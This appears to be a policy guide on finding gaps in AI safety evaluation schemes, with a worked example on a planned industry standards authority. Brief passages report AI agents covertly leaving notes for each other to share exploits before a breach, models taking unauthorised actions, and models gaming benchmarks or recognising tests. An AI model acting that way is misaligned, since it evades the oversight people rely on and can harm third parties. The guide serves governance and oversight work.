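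### A procedure

The first step is to write down the claim that the evaluation or certificate supports, including its limits. In 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the claim also covered future models within a specified scope, and concerned only autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bad medical advice falls outside that claim, so leaving it out of the report doesn't weaken the claim.

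The next step is to compare the scheme with a list of risks that its developers didn't write, because a scheme always looks complete against its own list. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a free database of more than 1,600 risks, is a good choice. Researchers collected the risks from published lists and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, including overreliance on AI, centralised power and risks from interacting agents. The database also records whether a person or an AI causes each risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Because it draws on existing lists, it won't contain a risk that nobody had written about.

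For each risk, ask these questions in order:

1. Does the scheme name the risk?
2. Has anyone described a scenario, a chain of events that leads from the model to the harm?
3. Does anyone measure something that would change if the risk grew?
4. Is there a threshold at which the measurement should lead to a decision?
5. Is a particular person or body responsible for that decision?
6. Does that body have a duty to act when a model crosses the threshold?
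7. Can an outsider contest the result?

The first "no" identifies the gap, and the governance question goes to the person or body who could change that answer to "yes". It makes sense to stop there, because a threshold is of little use if nobody measures anything. The fifth question is still worth checking, because a scheme may make someone responsible for a risk that nobody measures, and that person is then the obvious one to ask.

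### From "persuasion is not tested" to a question

Every signatory of the EU Code must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, so a reviewer who writes "persuasion is not tested" about a signatory's model is probably wrong. The seven questions help the reviewer find the real problem.

The Code names harmful manipulation as a risk. A scenario is easy to describe, such as a chatbot that quietly argues for one side of a referendum for weeks. A measurement exists too, since Velez and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 3,160 people. The fourth question, about the threshold, is harder. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for the document that signatories have to write. For cyber offence, it sets the threshold at a model that can solve hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. For harmful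 manipulation, it has a placeholder saying that someone should define a measurable tier. This doesn't show that any company's framework has the same gap, but it suggests where a reviewer should look.

Anthropic's treatment of persuasion shows why the wording of the question matters. Its March 2025 policy mentioned highly persuasive models but described this ability as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reply that evidence of a low risk would justify leaving it out, but that poor understanding does not. They are right that the two reasons are different, and a question should force the company to choose between them. The July 2026 policy still omits manipulation, though Anthropic may cover it in a separate document, so a reviewer could ask the company:

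*In which document do you define your tiers for harmful manipulation under the EU Code, what would a model have to do to reach the next tier, and which test would show that it had?*

Anthropic could answer with a title and two sentences. If it declined, the reviewer would know that the threshold is either missing or secret. The reviewer could also ask the AI Office whether every signatory's Model Report contains a measurable tier for this risk. "What is Anthropic doing about manipulation?" would be a poor question, because the company could answer it truthfully by describing any related project.

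The reviewer should also check that an honest answer is possible. Suppose someone demands a threshold of a one-percentage-point shift in opinion over eight weeks of ordinary use. Velez and colleagues' 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.35 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift, a study needs a standard error of about 0.36. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so the study would need

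(1.35 / 0.36)² ≈ 14

times as many people, or roughly 45,000. A developer might reasonably propose a cheaper threshold, based on how much one openly persuasive conversation shifts opinion and how often such conversations occur. A good question leaves room for that answer.

The same approach works for other gaps:

| Poor question | Better question | Addressee |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant safe for vulnerable patients? | Among patients who wrote on 20 or more days last quarter, how many received a reply that a clinician would have changed? | The vendor |
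| Do the models have the same blind spots? | Of 300 faults planted in draft replies, how many got past every checking model? | The vendor |
| Is the model's maker too powerful? | Who can use the model without its usual safeguards, and who outside the chief executive's control keeps the log? | The model's maker |
| Does anyone regulate unreleased models? | If a prototype damages another company's systems, must its developer tell you, and how soon? | The AI Office |

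The seventh question is whether outsiders can contest a result, and the answer can depend on who they are. Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's maker. The hospital's vendor probably qualifies. The hospital only uses the product, so it might have to persuade the vendor to complain, and it could write that requirement into their contract.

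### Five kinds of gap

Two empty cells can have different causes, and a remedy that fits one may do nothing for the other.

| Kind of gap | Remedy | Likely addressee |
|---|---|---|
| No method exists | Pay for research, and restrict use in the meantime | Research funders, government AI institutes |
| A method exists, but nobody uses it | Make it a condition of purchase or certification | The developer, standards bodies |
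| Results exist, but they are secret | Let a trusted outsider examine them and report what is missing | The developer, regulators |
| Another law already covers the risk | Refer the question, and check that someone enforces the law | The authority for that law |
| Nobody has the authority to act | Pass a law, or write the duty into a contract | Legislators, buyers |

Loss of control is the clearest case of a missing method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Demanding a numerical threshold would probably produce a number that means little. A more useful question is what the developer will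 not do until a method exists, such as letting agents change their own monitoring.

Evaluation methods also become less useful over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to show much. An evaluator who recorded that risk as "measured" in 2025 would need to check whether it still is.

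A method for counting joint failures across models exists, but few people use it. A certifier or a large customer could ask a benchmark operator for the count.

There can be a good reason to keep results secret. In the United States, a 2026 executive order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and publishing those tests might help attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the secrecy but objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also gives "trusted partners" early access to new models without public criteria for choosing the partners.

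The proposed remedies are a good example of specifying who should act. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards in secret, and the standards agency NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres would be independent of AI developers, because they don't rely on them for money, but less independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the department that would appoint them.

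If another law covers a risk that an AI code leaves out, the hospital often doesn't need to look further. For example, data-protection regulators can already investigate a leak of patient records. But the hospital should ask the regulator whether it has ever investigated a leak through an AI assistant, because a law that nobody applies to AI may offer little protection.

Gaps that exist because no one has authority over the problem are the hardest to close by asking. For example, no employer has a duty to find out whether every other employer's software rejects the same applicants, so writing to any of them would achieve nothing. The question should go to the city or national legislature.

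### Looking for risks that no list contains

Yu and colleagues classified their 210 benchmarks with a grid that risk managers often call the Rumsfeld matrix. Yu and colleagues define its two dimensions as awareness (whether anyone has the risk in mind) and understanding (whether there is evidence about how it causes failure). The hospital could fill in the grid like this:

| | Well understood | Poorly understood |
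|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators have it in mind** | *Known known:* a wrong dose in a single reply | *Known unknown:* false reassurance over many weeks |
| **Evaluators don't have it in mind** | *Unknown known:* nurses know that some patients never write about chest pain, only about "feeling tired" | *Unknown unknown:* by definition, no example |

The bottom-left cell is the easiest to deal with, because somebody already knows about the risks in it. Yu and colleagues give the example of models that perform worse on data unlike their training data. Machine-learning researchers have studied this for years, yet safety benchmarks seldom test it. The hospital can learn about many of the risks in this cell by talking to its nurses for an afternoon. For the bottom-right cell, it needs open-ended testing and incident reports, since nobody can write a specific question about a risk no one has thought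 of.

The hospital can at least estimate how much the developer's list of risks leaves out. Collman and colleagues want developers to state the chance that they fail to anticipate a dangerous ability. A developer's own records offer some evidence for that figure, so it wouldn't be purely invented. The hospital could ask how many of last year's serious incidents fell under a risk that the developer had listed beforehand. If four out of 20 didn't, the list missed a fifth of the serious incidents that people noticed.

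The grid helps to sort risks but doesn't generate many. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, does. Its starting point is that accidents often happen even though every component works as designed, because the people and machines that control the system have the wrong information or give the wrong command. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, such as a patient's death, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
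2. Draw who controls what, with an arrow for every command and another for every report that comes back.
3. For each command, work out how it could cause a hazard.
4. Ask what could lead someone to give, or fail to give, that command.

In the third step, analysts check four ways in which a command can go wrong. Take the vendor's decision to withdraw a faulty update:

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
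|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The update keeps producing wrong doses because the vendor never hears about them |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The vendor withdraws the assistant at noon without warning, and urgent messages sit unread |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vendor withdraws the update after a second weekend of errors |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The vendor restores the update before anyone has checked the fix |

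The fourth step leads almost directly to governance questions. If clinicians report wrong doses to the hospital's IT desk, and the desk has no channel for passing those reports to the vendor, the vendor can't know to act. The hospital can ask the vendor which address takes such reports, who reads them at weekends, and when they are forwarded to the model's maker. None of the vendor's tests would have revealed the missing channel, because the model answers them correctly.

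STPA takes a lot of work, gives no probabilities, and misses any organisation that the analysts forget to include in their diagram. It may take only a few meetings for a single agent on one ward, but a diagram of the whole AI industry would probably never be finished.

Another technique applies when a developer has published a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, made of claims and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer can look for *defeaters*, which are statements that would break the argument if true, by contradicting a claim, discrediting the evidence, or showing that the evidence doesn't support the claim. To find them, the reviewer takes each claim and completes the sentence "This wouldn't follow if…".

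The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is easy to search because it divides the argument into eight numbered claims. Anthropic thinks severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. That inference would fail if models' tendencies changed suddenly as they grew. Another reason is its assessment of the models' alignment, which would be weaker evidence if models recognised tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic lists both possibilities as limitations.

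Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. None of the four limitations Anthropic lists directly concerns this claim, so outsiders should examine it. A single plausible route to catastrophe that the company hadn't considered could refute it. A reviewer might ask Anthropic who outside the company has looked for such routes, how long they spent, and what it did with their suggestions.

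### Which questions to ask first

A few simple rules are enough for ranking, and a scoring formula would mostly add false precision. A question is worth ranking only if its answer could change a decision. Among those questions, irreversible harm ranks above reversible harm, and a gap moves up if it would hide other failures, as a broken monitor or mislabeled traffic would. The next considerations are how many people the harm would reach and how severe it would be. Ties go to the question that is easiest to answer.

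Yu and colleagues propose a way to estimate reach. They multiply the share of harmful test requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In real use, 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content. This gives

0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011 for self-harm, and

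0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009 for sexual content,

or about 1 query in 91,000 compared with 1 in 110. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content and a higher one for violence, but neither follows from their formula.) Sexual content comes out about 800 times as common, though the refusal rates looked fairly similar. A hospital should still ask about self-harm first, because one bad reply to a suicidal patient could be fatal. The calculation is helpful for comparing harms of similar severity, and misleading if someone uses it to rank everything.

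The hospital won't get through the whole list, so it needs a record of what it set aside. Collman and colleagues report that in the petroleum industry, a risk is "known" when the company has formally documented it, together with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit approval. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into known ones. The hospital could do the same by writing a page for each gap, signed by whoever decided to accept it.

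### METR's questions to Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best recent example of outsiders questioning a safety argument. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This matters to anyone relying on the conclusion, because the argument from limited abilities gets weaker with every new model.

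They also called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The risk has a name and a scenario, so the first of the seven questions answered "no" is the one about measurement. The question for Anthropic is then which of its results would have looked different if the risk had been higher.

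Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence that Anthropic described, but could not independently check the description. Even so, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public version would have concluded.

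METR made its most concrete requests in May, in its review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It asked for a better survey and for other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Inadequate reasoning is worth questioning even when the conclusion is right, because the developer will use it again for the next model.

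These questions had some effect. METR published a second review in May to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed the 11 February version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the revised version of 3 March.

By November, METR had much better access, but it could publish less of what it saw. For its assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether important findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, and METR warns that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator that lets companies keep results secret could require a table like this with little extra work.

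Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

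Gyges is right about authority. METR can't oblige Anthropic to act on an answer or even to give one, so the answer to the sixth and seventh questions is still "no". But the argument goes too far if it implies that the reviews are worthless, because METR published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Reviewers without authority can work out the right question, and the AI Office, which has it, could then put that question to the company.

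### How the procedure goes wrong

The most common mistake is trying to cover everything. Asking seven questions about each of the MIT repository's 1,600 risks would require 11,200 answers, which would take one person about 23 working weeks at five minutes each. Asking them about the 24 subdomains instead would require at most 168 answers, or 14 hours, and less if the reviewer stops at the first "no". The reviewer can then open the individual entries in the two or three subdomains that matter most. Sending each recipient only a few questions also helps, because a company that receives 60 will probably answer just the easy ones.

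The opposite mistake is to treat a risk as covered because the documents support a "yes" to each of the seven questions, even though nothing happens in practice. A framework might name a risk, define a threshold and appoint a committee that has never met. The simplest check is to ask when the measurement last changed a decision. If it never has, there may be an innocent reason, such as a new framework or a model far below the threshold, so the reviewer should then ask to see a dry run.

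Reviewers also report false gaps. Sometimes they look in the wrong document. For example, someone who read only Anthropic's own policy might conclude that Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Reviewers also sometimes overlook the reason given for an omission. METR's template deliberately leaves radiological weapons out of one tier because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because AI can't remove the difficulty of getting the material. A critic may dispute either reason.

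If the hospital reports a gap that doesn't exist and the developer can show the mistake, the developer has an excuse to ignore the hospital's other complaints. The hospital can avoid most false gaps by sending each draft question to its intended recipient before publishing or escalating anything, and allowing two weeks for a reply, which may just point to the page that answers the question.

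## Worked example: the standards authority planned by US AI companies

The seven questions also apply to a scheme that is still being planned, when gaps are easiest to close. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an authority that would write safety standards for the most capable AI models. If they go ahead, the hospital's vendor may say that its model "meets the authority's standards", and the hospital would need to know which risks those standards cover.

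### How the plan came about

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body to test frontier models before release. He suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, which fund it and have representatives on its board, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. FINRA reports to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

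*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the White House considered a version of this authority under SEC oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly opposed the idea in an August call with President Trump. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wanted a lighter system like the film industry's voluntary ratings. A draft executive order to create the body then failed to win enough support within the administration.

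The companies carried on without the government. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), promised to build voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". Six days later, OpenAI said it was working on Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

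The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, with no government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives its tentative name and three functions: setting standards for pre-release tests, setting standards for safety incident reporting, and certifying outside auditors. These details come from unnamed sources and may have changed. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch.

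### What is public and what isn't

The July essay is much more detailed than anything known about the companies' current plan, and the companies may keep or drop any part of it.

| | Hassabis's essay (July) | The companies' plan (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to test | Cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains"; agents that deceive or get round safety guardrails | Not public |
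| Who chooses the risks | The body, at first in consultation with the labs | Not public |
| Who sits on the board | Independent experts and open-source representatives, among others; no numbers | Not public |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Not public |
| Government oversight | Federal | None, according to reports |
| Models covered | Any above set benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country | Not public |
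| After a failed test | Nothing specified at first; later, no release in the US | Not public |

The board's composition matters because the board would probably settle disputes over which risks to test. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members, but that the balance can still shift if the public members acquire conflicts of interest. Hassabis would include independent experts but doesn't say whether they would have a majority.

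FINRA's funding model would also work differently with so few members. An average FINRA member pays about 0.03% of the total collected from member firms, and US law requires most brokerages to belong. If three companies split the new authority's costs equally, any one of them could cut the authority's income by a third by leaving. The authority's managers would know this when deciding whether to fail that company's model.

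The last row of the table shows the plan's weakest point. Hassabis wanted the tests to become compulsory once they had proved reliable, so that a model that failed couldn't go on sale in the US. Only a government can impose such a rule. A private authority could publish the failure or expel the company, but it couldn't stop the release unless its members had signed contracts giving it that power. FINRA is little help as a precedent here because, as The Next Web notes, it has hardly any role in approving new investment products.

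### The six categories

The companies haven't published a list of risks, so Hassabis's essay is the best guide to what the authority might cover. Until the authority has staff, the questions below should go to the three companies.

Hassabis's proposal would partly address abilities that appear after testing. The body would revise its evaluations, perhaps every three months at first, and replace those that had become too easy. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task a model can complete would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between revisions, so the schedule isn't excessive. Companies would also help to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. But the revised evaluations can detect new abilities in a model already on sale only if somebody runs them on it.

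*Which changes to a released model, such as new tools or more computing time, would oblige the company to submit it again?*

Neither the essay nor the reports mention correlated failure. This is a missed opportunity, since the body could count shared mistakes as well as a benchmark operator could. A single set of tests could also make models more alike, if every developer trains its models to pass them and neglects the same untested weaknesses. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests so that developers can't train for them, but that would help only with the risks on the list.

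*Will the authority publish how often models from different companies fail the same test items?*

The definition of a frontier model depends on benchmark scores, not the number of users, so the authority could miss harms that appear only with mass use. Hassabis exempts all models below the benchmark threshold, with start-ups and universities in mind, but the exemption could also apply to a cheap chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

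Incident reports could fill part of this gap if companies knew what to count. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models in July but said they stemmed from a few connected behaviours. Depending on the definition of an incident, these could count as 19 incidents or only a handful. Calculating an incident rate would also require a count of uses.

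*Must companies report the rate of serious harm in real use for all their widely used models, including those below the frontier?*

The proposed tests of agents would partly cover long autonomous work, although Hassabis doesn't say how long the tests would run. They might also come too late, because the review would begin at most 30 days before release, and the trouble that led to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began inside the company. Nolan reports, citing OpenAI's researchers, that in early May agents struggling with security tasks started leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and handed over tasks.

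The authority may well take this up, since Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent subject for industry standards and says OpenAI is developing a way to monitor its internal use systematically.

*How much unattended use inside a company would bring a model under the standards, even if the company never plans to release it?*

Hassabis proposes no test for concentration of power, and the authority might add to the problem. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest because he runs a smaller competitor, but the concern is reasonable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would find it much harder. The exemption for weaker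 models would protect a start-up only until it caught up with the companies that founded the authority, which is when they would have most reason to be strict with it.

*Could the founding companies, voting together, decide whether a rival's model passes?*

The essay also leaves out compounding risks, since it doesn't explain how the body would combine results from different domains into an overall judgement. The body could, however, coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary", a response broad enough to cover risks that build on each other. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide this. Rival labs that agree to slow down together might also need some assurance that they weren't breaking competition law.

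*Who could fail a model, or call for a slowdown, when every separate test had been a pass?*

### What the alternatives would answer

President Trump's June 2026 order on classified model tests, Executive Order 14409, already lets the NSA's director decide which models count as frontier models. Nolan reports that developers can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the scheme seems to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. Company staff would have limited access to the model during the review, which addresses a small part of the question about internal use. But the administration doesn't plan to publish the rules, so a hospital couldn't learn from them which tests a model had passed, let alone contest the result.

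Trump has since created a task force on superintelligence, but it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It therefore can't impose the missing duty to act.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". If the bill achieves this, outsiders would be able to contest a result, which is the subject of the seventh question. An open process would also give hospitals and patients' groups a place to argue for adding a risk.

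Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft does specify what follows a very bad result, but risks in most of the six categories would rarely meet that standard. Harm from mass use and the gradual loss of human influence may never be imminent.

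The draft also seems weaker than the proposal Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a few months earlier. According to Axios, he wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release immediately. The leaked draft wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic has said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

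The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is mainly about who audits whom. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so auditors would have less reason to please a developer in the hope of more work. Under the companies' plan, by contrast, a body set up by the developers would certify their auditors. The clearinghouse would protect auditors' independence better than any of the other proposals, but the paper doesn't settle which risks auditors should look for, and a company that expects a bad result can decline to opt in.

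Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit, gives the most direct answer to who decides. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have a federal regulator set binding standards, with advice from industry, government and independent researchers. The government could also act in an emergency, subject to prompt court review. This emergency power would supplement standards that apply all the time, unlike the one in Anthropic's draft.

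### Whether companies should write their own standards

The first argument for self-regulation is speed. Lehane wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory but thinks the labs can build voluntary standards immediately. The federal record partly justifies that impatience. The Next Web reports that a proposed 90-day mandatory review shrank to a 30-day voluntary one. Kahn reports that the head of the federal centre that tests AI models resigned in July after about three months in the job.

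Hassabis argues for industry funding because testing needs a lot of computing power and experts whom the labs also want to hire. Nguyen and colleagues worry about industry influence but accept that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. They also note that companies currently decide, one release at a time, what access outside evaluators get to a model. A standards body with developers as members could make access a condition of membership.

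Microsoft's chief executive supported Hassabis's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But the essay proposed a body with federal oversight, so their praise doesn't necessarily extend to one without it.

Supporters also disagree about what voluntary standards are for. Lehane says they should complement mandatory rules. Sacks, who prefers the film-ratings model, argues that Hollywood's standards were useful because they prevented more intrusive government action. If Sacks is right about this effect, voluntary AI standards could delay the mandatory rules that Lehane wants.

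Critics object mainly to the conflict of interest. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication CIO that self-regulation is "not viable". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling securities paid agencies to rate those securities.

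FINRA's record gives the critics some evidence. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year, FINRA labeled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, which may make it more likely to find fault, and a new power often takes time to use. Still, FINRA has legal authority and a federal agency overseeing it, and the companies' body would start with neither.

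Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear plan for making the tests mandatory. Zuckerberg, by contrast, objects that even a month's delay to a release would help China. The Next Web notes that no public analysis compares the disadvantages of such a delay with the safety it might add.

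Influence over the list of risks is harder to detect than lenient marking. If the authority passed a model that obviously failed a test, an employee might leak the result, but a risk that nobody tested has no result to leak. The founders could leave out risks in good faith by focusing on ones that are easy to measure or that security agencies already worry about. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public wouldn't trust a body that ignored its concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality.

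They propose splitting the work by who pays for it. Industry would fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, while only neutral funders would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would keep most of the benefits of self-regulation and remove the companies' financial influence from the decision where it does the most harm. It would be hard to find neutral funders and to persuade experts to write standards for less than a lab would pay them.

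A reviewer who can send the three founding companies only one question should therefore ask who could add a risk to the list if all three objected. A board with an independent majority would be a good answer. If the companies only promised to consult widely, they could still leave the risk out.
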